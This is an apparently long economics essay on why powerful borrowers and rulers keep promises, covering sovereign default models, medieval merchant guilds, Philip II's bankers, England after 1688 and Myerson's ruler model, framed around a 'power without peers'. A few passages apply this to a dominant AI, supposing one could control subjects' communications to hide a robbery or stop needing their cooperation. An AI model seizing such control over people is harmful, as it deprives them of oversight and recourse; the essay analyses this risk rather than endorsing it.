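Imagine many small countries with a δ of 0.9 and no economic growth. Half earn 150 in even years and 50 in odd ones, and the other half the reverse. In equilibrium, the interest rate is zero, and each country can borrow up to 22.4 if all have the same limit. In a good year, a country repays 22.4, lends another 22.4 to countries having a bad year, and consumes 105.3. In its next bad year, it collects the 22.4 it lent, borrows another 22.4, and consumes 94.7.

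If it defaulted in a good year, it could smooth its consumption only by saving. It would save 44.7 and consume 105.3 that year, then withdraw the 44.7 in the bad year and consume 94.7. Default would leave it no better or worse off. At a positive interest rate, it would have been better off.

In a growing economy, the critical interest rate is the growth rate. If output grows at 2 per cent and the interest rate is also 2 per cent, a country can repay its old debt with new debt for ever, and the debt stays the same share of output. Hellwig and Lorenzoni call this exact roll-over, and prove that debt limits leave borrowers just willing to repay if and only if the limits allow it.

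The market pushes the rate towards that level from both sides. When the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, countries prefer to default and save, so lenders cannot safely let them borrow and the rate has to fall. When the interest rate is below the growth rate, the right to borrow is a source of free income, so countries compete for loans and drive the rate up.

A storage vault undoes cheating the cheater but not this result, because even a perfect vault pays only as much as a deposit when growth is zero, and less when growth is positive. The weakness is that the market itself depends on expectations. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that this kind of debt is equivalent to unbacked paper money, which people accept because they expect others to accept it later. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody lends. Bulow and Rogoff's model still applies to a single country that faces a world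 interest rate above its growth rate.

A borrower at its borrowing limit is only just willing to repay. Any small extra gain from default, such as popularity at home, would be enough to stop it from repaying. Subjects who depended on a promise supported this way would have no margin of safety.

### What defaulters have lost in practice

The evidence that default has a price is clearest for the nineteenth century. Tomz and Wright report the results of a 2007 study by Tomz of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870. Only Greece managed to borrow while in default, and it first had to obtain guarantees from England, France and Russia. Tomz also compared what 30 governments paid to borrow in 1872:

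| Borrower's record | Interest rate in 1872 |
|---|---|
| Good | About 5.5 per cent |
| No record, or a default further in the past | Above 8 per cent |
| Recent default | Above 25 per cent |

Significant differences in how investors treated governments remained after Tomz allowed for the countries' debts and export earnings. Investors treated a government without a record much like one that had once defaulted, so a government had to earn a good name.

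These figures would be weak evidence about reputation if investors had been relying on military force. Mitchener and Weidenmier consider armed debt collection common and effective before 1913. Tomz argues that creditor governments generally neither used nor threatened force on behalf of bondholders, and that even the 1902 intervention against Venezuela was about other claims. Investors lent to countries that their governments could not coerce. Debtors also repaid militarily strong creditors no more often than weak ones, which is hard to explain if they paid because of force.

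For much of the twentieth century, war and capital controls kept most countries from borrowing abroad, whatever their repayment record. Studies of later decades found only modest penalties for default. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Borensztein and Panizza, 2008) concluded that the costs were significant but short-lived. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009), a literature review, found limited support for theories based on sanctions or exclusion, and more support for theories that stress the damage a default does at home.

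Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, blame the weak results on a crude measure. Earlier studies recorded only whether a country had defaulted, so a short delay in payment counted the same as the loss of nine-tenths of the money. Cruces and Trebesch instead estimated the haircut, the percentage of the old debt's present value that creditors lost when they exchanged it for new debt. They covered 180 restructurings in 68 countries up to 2010. The average haircut was 37 per cent, but half were below 23 or above 53 per cent.

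They then examined the spread, the extra interest a government's bonds pay over United States Treasury bonds. The sample contained monthly spreads for 47 countries from 1993 to 2010, including 23 that had restructured their debts. They too found that the effect disappeared after two years when they used the crude measure, but it lasted longer when they used haircuts. A haircut 22 percentage points larger (one standard deviation) was associated with a spread about 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. In their strictest model, which also controls for debt, credit ratings and political risk, the difference was 1.1 points in years four and five and 1.6 points in years six and seven.

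Governments that imposed larger losses, or haircuts, on their creditors also tended to be shut out of foreign credit for longer. After 67 final restructurings, governments took 5.1 years on average to regain at least partial access. The average was 2.3 years after haircuts below 30 per cent and 6.1 years after larger ones. When creditors had lost more than 60 per cent, a government's estimated chance of still being shut out after ten years was more than half.

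Cruces and Trebesch warn that they may have observed punishment, reputation or neither. Countries that impose large losses may simply be in worse shape, and statistical controls cannot rule this out completely. Fourakis (2022) raises the possibility of reverse causation, in which a terrible reputation leads to default by making debt expensive to roll over.

It is also unclear whether high interest rates punish anyone. Tomz and Wright cite a study by Klingen, Weder and Zettelmeyer, which found that investors in emerging-market debt earned no more between 1970 and 2000 than holders of US Treasury bonds. The higher rates therefore seem to have done little more than cover expected losses. A government that expects to default again suffers much less from such rates than a reformed one that means to repay, because it will not pay them for long.

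Lenders do seem to care why a country defaulted. Tomz and Wright describe work by Dias, Richmond and Wang, who found that half of all defaulters had not regained normal access to credit within seven years of the end of the default. Half of the defaulters that had suffered a natural disaster regained it within three years. This fits Grossman and Van Huyck's distinction between excusable default and repudiation better than the evidence on output does.

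### Recent evidence

Esteves, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *The aftermath of sovereign debt crises: a narrative approach*, estimated the losses from default in 50 economies between 1870 and 2010. Default and recession often have a common cause, so they used historical accounts to pick out crises unlikely to have been caused by the state of the economy. Output fell by up to 3.2 per cent of GDP and returned to its earlier level after five years. Crises that began with political turmoil, supply shocks or worsening terms of trade led to larger losses than those that began with a fall in demand.

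Even a loss of 3.2 per cent of GDP in each of the five years would total only 16 per cent of one year's GDP. By Tomz and Wright's figures, the foreign debts of 72 poorer countries peaked at about 40 per cent of their national income in 1987. An average haircut of 37 per cent on debt of that size would save about 15 per cent of a year's income. By this rough estimate, a default costs at most about as much as it saves. Some of that cost is unrelated to reputation, since a default can also hurt banks and firms at home.

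The penalty also depends on how long creditors can afford to hold out. *Default and Interest Rate Shocks* (Almeida, Esquivel and colleagues, 2026) examines 17 restructurings that followed defaults between 1999 and 2020. When the real interest rate in the United States was one percentage point higher, the haircut was 6 to 7 points larger. Ecuador obtained a haircut of 65 per cent in June 2009, when the rate was relatively high. Antigua and Barbuda settled that December, after the rate had fallen, and its creditors lost nothing.

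Almeida and colleagues explain this by the cost of waiting. When interest rates are high, lenders lose more by holding debt that pays nothing, so they settle for less. In their model of Mexico in the early 1980s, a sharp rise in rates triggers a default 21 per cent of the time if lenders bargain in this way, and 5 per cent of the time if a default always wipes out the whole debt. Seventeen cases is a small sample, but the result makes haircuts a less reliable measure of bad faith, since some large ones reflect impatient creditors. Subjects who withheld work to punish an enforcer would face the same pressure to settle if they needed the income more urgently than the enforcer did.

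Researchers still disagree about which penalties for default matter. Eberhardt's *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default* compares explanations for default in developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015 and finds larger effects for reputation and international spillovers than for punishment or domestic politics. Niermann's *Can bond vigilantes be reassured by a higher economic cost of default* reports that markets' expectations of default respond to the cost a government would bear. But its evidence comes from court rulings, where an outside enforcer raised that cost, and a power without peers has no such enforcer.

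The models that rescue reputation do not need a court that can compel the borrower to pay, but each depends on something that the borrower does not control:

| Reply to Bulow and Rogoff | What the defaulter loses | Outside party or market condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating the cheater | Any safe partner for borrowing or saving | Rival lenders whom no court binds and who know who owes whom; no good way to store wealth at home |
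| Bankers who may also default | Access to both loans and savings | Banks that are free to keep a government's deposits |
| General reputation | Investment, trade agreements and alliances | Partners with something lasting to offer, who treat a default as a sign of character |
| Low interest rates | The right to borrow, but not the right to save | A credit market in which interest does not exceed growth and new lenders keep arriving |

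## How have weaker parties held strong rulers to their promises?

Medieval merchants could punish a ruler who robbed them only by staying away. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, concluded that once trade had grown large, merchants were safe only if they belonged to a guild, an association that could order all its members to stay away.

### Why one merchant's boycott deters nobody

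Suppose that when x merchants visit a city, their trade is worth x(2,000 − x) marks. Trade peaks at a million marks, when 1,000 merchants come. The city taxes trade at 10 per cent and spends 5 per cent on protecting the merchants, so it clears 50,000 marks at that peak. If it takes one merchant's tax but leaves him to be robbed, it saves 50 marks. The merchants come every five years, so an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.9 becomes about 0.6 between visits.

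| Who stays away afterwards | Value of trade at each later visit | What the city loses, in present value |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 999,999 | 0.08 |
| The victim and 24 friends | 999,375 | 47 |
| All but 500 merchants | 750,000 | 18,750 |
| Everyone | 0 | 75,000 |

The thousandth merchant adds only one mark to the value of trade, because he mostly takes business from the other 999. If the city cheats him, it saves 50 marks and loses almost nothing later. If he persuades 24 friends to stay away too, the city loses 47 marks and still comes out slightly ahead. Greif and colleagues prove that if each merchant is a small enough part of a full market, the city gains by cheating a few of them, however patient it is (at any discount factor below 1).

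If merchants relied on individual boycotts, they could trust this city only while no more than 500 of them came, and a quarter of the possible trade would be lost. If all the merchants would boycott the city together, the most it could save by cheating is 50,000 marks, by protecting nobody, and it would then lose 75,000. Its incentive to keep its promise now depends on its average profit per merchant, which is large, rather than its profit on the last one to arrive.

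The threat of a boycott protects merchants only if the ruler makes enough profit from their trade. If the tax were 7 per cent, the city would clear only 20,000 marks at each visit. A complete boycott would cost it 30,000, and it would do better to cheat everyone.

Rulers sometimes attacked one group of merchants and spared others. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif's later account of the guilds, mentions two attacks on the Genoese quarter of Constantinople that left other Italian merchants unharmed. Those merchants had little reason to give up their own trade.

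### Why boycotts leak

A boycott rewards merchants who break it. The merchant who added one mark to a full market would bring trade worth 1,999 marks to an empty one, so the city would treat him well. In the example, 500 merchants could safely return one by one, each protected only by the threat to leave again. Even with those 500 back, the boycott would cost the city 18,750 marks. That is enough to deter the city from cheating one merchant, but it would gain by cheating more than 375 at once.

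Greif and colleagues show that a boycott can hold in equilibrium if the city robs anyone who breaks it, since then nobody will. They find this equilibrium implausible, because a city desperate for trade would have to rob the few merchants still willing to come.

Their solution is a guild that can punish its own members. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights and toll exemptions in their home towns, and a member who ignored a boycott abroad could lose the income from these privileges. A Flemish rule of 1240 barred such a merchant from selling, lodging or eating with the others. The German towns punished breaches of their embargo on Novgorod with death and confiscation of the goods. In 1343, during Genoa's embargo on Tabriz in Persia, a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board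 of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso because he had carried no merchandise.

This theory also explains why powerful rulers often welcomed foreign guilds. Merchants could trust a ruler's promises if he could be punished for breaking them, and that trust brought him more trade. The economist Roger Myerson uses a similar idea in his model of a ruler's court.

### Sicily, Bruges and Tabriz

The Muslim ruler of Sicily began charging Jewish traders from the Maghreb a 10 per cent tariff on imports around 1050, although Islamic law set the rate at 5 per cent. The traders stopped coming and sent their goods to Tunisia, a rival trading centre. After a year he withdrew the extra tariff. The traders managed this without a formal guild, but it helped that the tariff hit all of them at once, that they could see exactly how far it exceeded the legal rate, and that they had another port to use.

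German merchants had a much harder time in Bruges, where they obtained trading privileges in 1252 and set up a Kontor, an office run by six elected aldermen. The city kept violating the privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign traders moved their business to nearby Aardenburg, and after two years of negotiation Bruges promised to do better. It then kept its promises to the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but went on mistreating the Germans.

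Greif attributes the difference to the Kontor's weakness. It represented only the Germans present in Bruges, and it could not punish a merchant in his home town.

The towns acquired that power in another dispute. In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, German towns stopped selling Norway grain, flour, vegetables and beer, and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Merchants from Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns shut Bremen out of every Kontor. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, without the other foreigners, and this time Bruges respected the agreements that followed. Its trade grew for about fifty years.

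Around 1350 the two sides fell out over compensation for damage that German merchants suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. The towns, by now organised as the Hanseatic League, held their first general assembly in 1356 and took control of the Kontor. They imposed a new embargo in 1358 and threatened to expel forever any town or merchant who broke it. Bruges tried to split them by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen accepted, but it was not a member of the League. Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges agreed to a settlement, and the merchants had their rights written down in much greater detail so that the city could not reinterpret them later.

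Genoa's embargo on Tabriz failed to protect its traders. The ruler had confiscated the goods of many Genoese in 1340, and four years later his ambassadors promised compensation and good treatment. The embargo ended and traders flocked back, but they were then robbed and many of them died. The losses came to 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, his predecessor's record led them to demand guarantees that he could not give, so they stayed away even though they badly wanted the trade.

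### Doubts about the guilds

von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, accept that guilds coordinated boycotts but dispute that they had to discipline their members. They point out that merchants usually demanded compensation and ended a boycott once they received it. In 1407, for example, the English government negotiated compensation for Hanseatic merchants whom English pirates had robbed, because it feared an embargo on English cloth.

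A demand for compensation gives the city a reason to betray anyone who breaks the boycott. Suppose the guild in the example demands 83 marks for the merchant the city cheated, just enough to cancel the city's gain by the next visit. If 500 other merchants trade despite the boycott, the city can earn 37,500 marks from them at each visit. But it would do better to rob them once, pay the 83 marks and go back to earning 50,000 at each visit. The merchants can foresee this, so they stay away without any threat from the guild.

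The argument shows that discipline was not logically necessary, but the merchants who posted ships in the straits and expelled Bremen evidently did not want to do without it. The argument also requires the guild to limit its membership and protect only its own members. Von der Fehr and Harbord note that such a guild would be tempted to keep trade low and its members' profits high.

They add that the case for guilds depends on what a ruler gains by cheating. If a city that fails to protect merchants saves only the extra cost of protecting them, a boycott by the victims alone may be enough to deter it. If the city seizes their goods, as the ruler of Tabriz did, the original result stands and guilds are still needed. An enforcer that robs departing communities is like the city that seizes goods.

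In *Social Capital and Collusion*, Dessí and Ogilvie (2003) reject the theory altogether. They point out that most guilds were associations of local traders who dealt with their own ruler and never needed protection from a foreign one. In the longer version of the paper, they report that merchants in Pisa, for example, founded a guild at home in 1075 and began naming consuls in foreign ports only in the following century. Guilds also made trade more dangerous by fighting one another over privileges.

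Their evidence on boycotts is the most damaging. A large trading centre usually had at least half a dozen competing foreign guilds. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 after the ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading. When Venice boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants from smaller nations took up the business. Even during the embargo of 1358, merchants from some Hanseatic towns smuggled goods to Bruges.

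Dessí and Ogilvie think that rulers supported guilds because guilds paid them. A medieval ruler could not tell how much a distant town traded, so a tax collector could report a bad year and keep the difference. A guild could instead pay a fixed sum in advance, in return for a monopoly and exemption from other taxes. The ruler got his money, the guild's members got high prices, and consumers and excluded traders bore the cost.

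In this account, the ruler must still be held to a promise, because he could take the advance payment and then cancel the monopoly. In the model of Dessí and Ogilvie, a patient enough ruler does not do this, because no group of merchants would ever pay him in advance again. Reputation therefore restrains the ruler, but in a way that benefits an organised few and harms everyone else. An enforcer could likewise deal honestly with the communities whose cooperation it needs most while robbing poor or isolated ones that try to leave.

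Each theory can be true of different guilds. The monopoly theory better fits the many local guilds, but the events in Bruges between 1280 and 1309 are hard to explain without some threat of collective action, because the city treated the same Germans differently once they could act together.

### Philip II and the Genoese bankers

Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, built up debts worth 60 per cent of his country's output and stopped paying his bankers four times, but they kept lending to him. Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, studied 438 of his short-term loan contracts from 1566 to 1600 to find out why.

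The largest of these defaults came in September 1575 and covered 12.3 million ducats, almost twice the Crown's annual revenue. A group of Genoese bankers who held about 70 per cent of the debt negotiated together, and nobody lent the king anything until they settled in 1577. He repaid 62 per cent on average, in long-term bonds backed by new taxes. Individual bankers lost between 30 and 58 per cent, and they lent him another 4.2 million ducats. After the default of 1596, which covered 5.4 million ducats, the two sides settled within about a year and the bankers lost 20 per cent.

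Conklin (1996), in *The Theory of Sovereign Debt and Spain under Philip II*, attributes the settlement of 1577 to a sanction by the king's Genoese lenders. They also moved money from Spain to his army in Flanders, and after he defaulted they stopped the transfers. The unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp in November 1576, and soon afterwards the king began to negotiate. If Conklin is right, this was a case of the direct punishment that Bulow and Rogoff thought sovereign lending depended on.

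Drelichman and Voth checked how much money had reached Flanders. German and Spanish bankers transferred 2.1 million ducats in the two years after the default, and the Crown shipped another 400,000. That came to 1.25 million a year, slightly more than the average of the four years before. The mutineers were owed 123,000 écus in August 1576, while Philip had sent 400,000 since May and set aside 300,000 of it for them. Spanish troops in Flanders mutinied 32 times during his reign. They think this mutiny became a disaster because the governor had died in March and left nobody with the authority to end it.

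These figures make it hard to believe that the Genoese drove the army to revolt by withholding money. Drelichman and Voth think that the refusal to lend was enough by itself, and that it held because of the cheat-the-cheater mechanism that Kletzer and Wright described in theory. The best evidence is how the Fuggers behaved. The king had exempted this German banking family from the default because he needed them to move money. When their agent in Spain proposed a new loan, Hans Fugger wrote to his brother in September 1576 that the agent had to be stopped, because the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then include the family in the default. The Fuggers did not lend again until 1580.

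The Genoese had other reasons to stay together. Twenty-seven of the 63 families that lent to the king were linked through joint loans, and they supplied 72 per cent of the money. They also held collateral for one another and collected one another's debts. When two bankers lent the king 80,000 ducats in 1569, half of the repayment was to come through six other Genoese. A banker who settled separately with the king would have left some of his money with the people he had betrayed. The king's agents tried to arrange separate deals in 1576 and 1596 and failed both times.

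Philip could not easily rely on savings instead of borrowing, either. In 1567 a Genoese banker failed to return a royal deposit of 300,000 ducats, and another banker had to cover the loss. Kletzer and Wright assume this situation, in which neither side can rely on a court.

Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2015), in *Philip II against the Cortes and the credit freeze of 1575-1577*, argue that the king defaulted for a different reason, to put pressure on the cities of Castile. Eighteen main cities, represented in an assembly called the Cortes, paid the Crown a fixed sum in tax, which limited how many long-term bonds the Crown could issue. In 1574 Philip demanded three times as much tax, and the cities resisted.

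The Genoese bankers had raised much of what they lent from savers in Castile, so when the king stopped paying them, they stopped paying their depositors. Credit dried up, banks failed, and the great trade fairs at Medina del Campo ceased. Meanwhile, the king protected the Genoese from their creditors and let them keep collecting what others owed them. After more than two years, the cities agreed to double their payments. The king immediately lifted the suspension, on terms he and the bankers had settled nine months earlier.

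That delay is difficult to explain if the bankers' refusal to lend was all that mattered. On this reading, the ruler broke his word to one group to extract money from another, and succeeded. The bankers may still have been able to hold out for 62 per cent because he would need them again. But the episode is weaker evidence for the power of a lending freeze than Drelichman and Voth suggest.

Philip never rescheduled his long-term bonds, although his advisers discussed it. In *Debt policy under constraints*, Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley explain that for the safest of these bonds, each town collected its taxes, paid the interest to its own bondholders, and sent the king what was left. To default on these, he would first have had to take over tax collection from the towns. The bondholders had less need to trust him than the bankers did, because the money they were owed never passed through his hands.

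### England before and after 1688

Charles II of England partly funded his 1672 war against the Dutch by suspending payments to the goldsmith bankers who had lent to him. The suspension, known as the Stop of the Exchequer, covered a little over one million pounds, about a year's tax revenue, according to Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History*. The editor of the Treasury's records on British History Online considered it the first acknowledged bankruptcy in English history.

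Charles also defaulted selectively. The Treasury accounts on British History Online show that he kept repaying private individuals who had lent to him before the Stop. One of them, John Sherland, made his loan in July 1670 and received a payment within six months of the default. Charles thus spared many small lenders who might otherwise have sided with the bankers.

After Charles II's default, the bankers and their depositors pressed their claims persistently in Parliament and the courts, according to the Japanese study *チャールズ二世の「国庫支払停止」と「銀行家債務」*. But Tax Research UK's *Money from 1672 to 1694 the years of change* (2021) reports that they never got their principal back. In 1706 the government added the debt to the new national debt at half its original value and began paying regular interest of 3 per cent. The writer Moshe Milevsky has calculated that the investors' return over the 34 years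 to 1706 was 0.01 per cent.

In 1688 William of Orange landed in England with a Dutch army, James II fled, and Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary. In their 1989 article *Constitutions and Commitment*, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the settlement that followed made the government's promises believable. The Crown could no longer raise taxes or alter the terms of its loans without Parliament, where many wealthy people sat. Judges became harder to dismiss, and a king who ignored these limits risked losing the throne as James had.

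Lenders seem to have trusted the government more after 1688. Its debt rose from about 1 million pounds that year to nearly 17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent by the end of the 1730s.

Later researchers have questioned how much of this the constitution explains. In 1996 Gregory Clark found no sign that private rates of return had responded to the events of 1688, as they should have if property had suddenly become safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh reported in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and rose and fell with its wars, so if the new institutions did reassure lenders, they did so slowly.

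David Stasavage raised the more basic objection that Parliament could also default, and no higher body would have stopped it. He attributed the fall in interest rates largely to the Whigs, whose members included many of the government's creditors, and found that lenders were more confident when the Whigs were in power. On his account, the government kept its word because its creditors had a large share in running it. That protects creditors well, but it offers little to people who are about to leave and will have no say afterwards.

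### What the weaker side needed

The victims in these cases had to hear about a breach and agree that it was one before they could punish anyone. A doubled tariff is easy to recognise, but a city that protects foreign merchants carelessly can always say that it did its best. That is why the Hanseatic towns insisted on detailed terms in 1360. When merchants from five towns in and around Flanders agreed in 1261 to boycott dishonest wool sellers in England, they dealt with the same difficulty by appointing one man in each town to judge complaints. The rulers had little power to stop victims from telling each other about a breach. An AI that controlled its subjects' communications might be able to keep them from learning about a robbery.

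The victims also needed somewhere to organise where the ruler could not reach them. The Hanseatic assembly met in Germany, and the Genoese families had their own republic. Dessí and Ogilvie note that Barcelona's merchants kept their privileges in Tunis and Alexandria in the 1250s and 1260s only because King James I was willing to threaten the Muslim rulers on their behalf. As European states grew stronger, they took over protecting merchants abroad, and the guilds became less necessary. English creditors found protection inside the country, in Parliament, but it took a foreign army to establish that protection.

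Much of the weaker side's leverage came from the stronger side's rivals and enemies. The Sicilian ruler lost business to Tunisia, and Bruges lost business to Aardenburg. Philip's lenders could count on him to return for more loans because Castile was at peace for only six months of his 42-year reign.

But war also made rulers break their promises. Philip was fighting in Flanders and the Mediterranean when he defaulted in 1575, and he feared an English invasion when he defaulted again in 1596. Charles wanted money to fit out a fleet. An enemy makes lenders' future trust more valuable to a ruler, but also increases what he gains by seizing their money now. A ruler without peers would have neither the constant need for loans nor the emergencies that made robbing lenders so attractive. Every ruler here had both, so none of these cases clearly shows how such a power would behave.

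## Does having no rivals weaken the restraint or strengthen it?

German merchants could move their trade from Bruges to Aardenburg, and Philip II could look for a German lender when the Genoese refused him. Under a power without peers, neither side would have such an alternative. Its subjects could punish it only by producing less, but it would find that punishment harder to escape because it would have nobody else to employ or borrow from.

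Both changes affect the enforcer's fallback payoff, which is 4 units a period in the running example. With that payoff, the enforcer stays honest only if its discount factor (δ) is at least 0.893.

If there is a rival next door, the subjects all move there after a robbery, and the enforcer brings in foreign workers to replace them. If the foreigners yield 2 units a period, δ only has to reach 0.862, so the rival makes the enforcer easier to trust. If they yield 7 units, δ has to reach 0.943, so the rival makes the enforcer harder to trust. The result depends on whether the subjects can replace their ruler more easily than the ruler can replace them.

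### Hoarding without a bank

In Bulow and Rogoff's theorem, the defaulter escapes punishment by saving abroad. A power without peers has no foreign bank to save in, but it may not need one if it can hoard. Bulow and Rogoff mention stockpiles of precious metals alongside bank accounts and shares.

However patient it is, the country that earns 150 in good years and 50 in bad ones does better to store what it owes than to repay it, if less than about 9 per cent of what it stores spoils before the bad year.

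When losses are larger, patience matters again. The table shows how patient a country with logarithmic utility must be to prefer repaying, if it stores the amount that suits it best.

| Share of the stockpile that spoils before the bad year | Lowest δ at which repaying is better |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | none below 1 |
| 9.1 per cent | none below 1 |
| 20 per cent | 0.78 |
| 50 per cent or more | 0.66 |

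In the last row, the threshold is the same as for a country that cannot save at all.

The lack of outside partners therefore restrains a power only if it wants things it can't store. Gold keeps for centuries and grain for a few years. An enforcer that seizes a fleet can use the ships for decades, but it can't store the labor needed to repair them.

### A ruler who needs soldiers

Subjects who fight for a ruler have a different kind of leverage, because they can let a challenger win. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a ruler who promises to reward such supporters but may later break the promise.

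The ruler controls an island that yields an income of R a year. Challengers arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, so a λ of 0.2 means one every five years. Each time, the ruler has to win a battle to stay in power, and he needs captains who will bring troops. If n captains fight for him and m for the challenger, his chance of winning is

p = nᵃ / (nᵃ + mᵃ),

where a higher a gives the larger army a greater advantage. Equal armies each win half the time. If a is 1.5, a ruler with twice as many captains as his challenger wins 74 per cent of the time.

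In Myerson's model, fighting costs each captain c, and only future income can repay him. He will fight only if the ruler promises him at least c(δ + λ)/p a year, where δ is the discount rate, the percentage by which a payment loses value for each year of delay. He asks for more when battles are frequent (high λ) and when his side is likely to lose (low p).

After a victory, the ruler can enjoy the island's income without his captains until the next challenger arrives. Myerson considers three ways in which the captains might respond if he then stops paying one of them:

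- An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately. The cheated captain deserts, but the others don't find out.
- In a weak court the captains meet regularly, so a complaint, or even an empty seat, warns them all. Nobody fights for the ruler when the next challenger arrives.
- In a strong court the captains' loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once, and the ruler falls.

An absolute ruler is tempted to cut his payroll quietly, which makes it hard for him to recruit a large army. Myerson shows that the ruler would be better off if he could credibly promise to keep more captains than they would otherwise believe he'll keep. He can make that promise credible by letting the captains talk to one another, although this gives them power over him.

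How much can a ruler with a weak court credibly promise? Let B be the total he pays his captains each year. If he is honest, he keeps R − B a year until the next challenger arrives. He survives that battle with probability p and is then back where he started. The value of his position, V, is therefore

V = (R − B)/(δ + λ) + pVλ/(δ + λ),

which gives

V = (R − B)/(δ + λ − λp).

If he cheats, he keeps all of R until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth R/(δ + λ). Honesty is at least as good when

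(R − B)/(δ + λ − λp) ≥ R/(δ + λ).

Rearranging gives the largest share of his income that he can credibly promise:

B/R ≤ λp/(δ + λ).

The following figures are a calculation from Myerson's formula, with equal armies, so that p is one half.

| Challengers arrive on average | Largest credible share at a discount rate of 5 per cent | At 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| every 5 years | 40 per cent | 48 per cent |
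| every 50 years | 14 per cent | 33 per cent |
| every 500 years | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |
| never | 0 | 0 |

Patience helps a ruler make credible promises to his captains if he expects challengers, but without that expectation he can't credibly promise them anything. An absolute ruler faces the same limit, because he can credibly keep only an army that a ruler with a weak court could also keep.

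A strong court removes the limit on how much a ruler can credibly promise. If he would lose power as soon as he cheated, he prefers to pay as long as anything is left for him, so he can credibly promise almost all of R, however rarely challengers arrive. But this requires the captains to have someone to replace him with, and they have no one under a power without peers.

Competition for power favours rulers whose own followers can remove them. In one of Myerson's examples, the island yields 90, a battle costs each captain 5, challengers come every five years on average, the discount rate is 5 per cent and the parameter a is 1.5. Leaders with strong courts then recruit 30 captains each and pay each captain 2.5 a year, using 83 per cent of the income. A leader with a weak court who faced such a rival could not recruit anyone, because captains would know that ruling would be worth at most 109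 to him if he paid them and 360 if he paid nobody.

Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorised their own courts for years. Myerson treats such tyrants as exceptions, because a regime eventually faces outside challenges, and a leader expected to become a tyrant could not have found followers at the start. A power without peers no longer faces such challenges or needs to attract its first followers. Rivalry may also have increased the number of people rulers had to treat well. Myerson notes that states often extended political rights when war forced them to win the loyalty of larger armies.

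Even a good court protects only the people its members care about. Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat people whom the courtiers regard as aliens without losing the courtiers' trust. But they may treat a breach of the constitution as if the ruler had cheated one of them, especially if he swore to uphold it when recruiting them. A right to leave would be safe under such a ruler if his supporters saw it as their own, but not if they thought of leavers as deserters.

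Myerson assumes that the ruler needs his captains only in battle, and justifies this with a story about peasants who meet in pairs at ripe fields. A peasant who harvests alone gains, but if both try, they fight and both lose. If a recognised ruler names one of them to harvest, both obey because each expects the other to. The ruler can sell these decisions and live on the proceeds without an army. But the fields in the story are already ripe, and a ruler has more to lose when his subjects must first decide whether to plant.

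### Households that stop saving

In *Sustainable Plans*, Chari and Kehoe (1990) study a government that has no rival or challenger. It governs many households, each too small to influence its policy. In their numerical example, each household receives 10 units of goods per period, which it can consume or save. Whatever it saves doubles in value. The government then sets its taxes, which must raise 25 units per household.

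Its best plan is to promise a tax of 50 per cent on the doubled savings. This leaves households with just what they put in, so they are willing to save everything. The tax raises 10 units, and a tax on wages raises the other 15.

After households have saved, the government is tempted to take all 20 units. It would then need only 5 from wages. This is attractive because a tax on wages discourages work, while a tax on goods already saved discourages nothing in that period. But households that have seen this happen will expect it again, so they stop saving. From then on the government has to raise all 25 units from wages.

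Chari and Kehoe show that the government keeps its promise if

δ(U − U₀)/(1 − δ) ≥ U₁ − U,

where δ is again the discount factor. U is people's welfare in each period while the promise holds, U₁ is their welfare in the period of the seizure, and U₀ is their welfare in each period afterwards. This is the basic condition with welfare in place of income. In the example, a discount factor of about 0.1 is enough, so even a very impatient government would keep its word.

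Each household stops saving because it expects to lose whatever it saves. It acts in its own interest and only has to know what taxes the government has set in the past, so the households don't need a guild or a court. The government has no boycott to break, because no household is making a sacrifice for the others.

This result looks stronger than it would be for most rulers because the model assumes that the government wants what its households want, and so suffers whenever they do. Suppose instead that a ruler cares only about what it can collect from savings. It gets 10 units a period if it is honest. If it seizes the savings, it gets 20 units in that period and nothing afterwards. By the basic condition, it will stay honest only if its δ is at least 0.5, which is still not demanding.

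But the model also assumes that savings last for only one period, so the government can never seize more than that period's savings. If people had built up 60 units of ships and machines, the same selfish ruler would face the much higher thresholds of the running example.

Chari and Kehoe seem to contradict Myerson because the people in their models supply different things. A power needs captains only if it has to fight, but it benefits from households' savings in every period. A power without rivals therefore loses little by cheating soldiers but loses as much as ever by cheating savers, provided that it still needs what the savers would have built. A dominant AI might not need it.

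The tax in Chari and Kehoe's model also falls on every household, so nobody can doubt that it concerns them. If an enforcer robbed only the people who left, the remaining subjects might think the robbery didn't concern them.

### Whether sellers behave better with competitors

*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner 2002) begins with an argument by the economist Bengt Holmström about a monopolist whose effort customers cannot see. If the monopolist always worked hard, its customers would eventually become so sure of its effort that they would blame any bad result on bad luck, and it would then have no reason to keep working hard.

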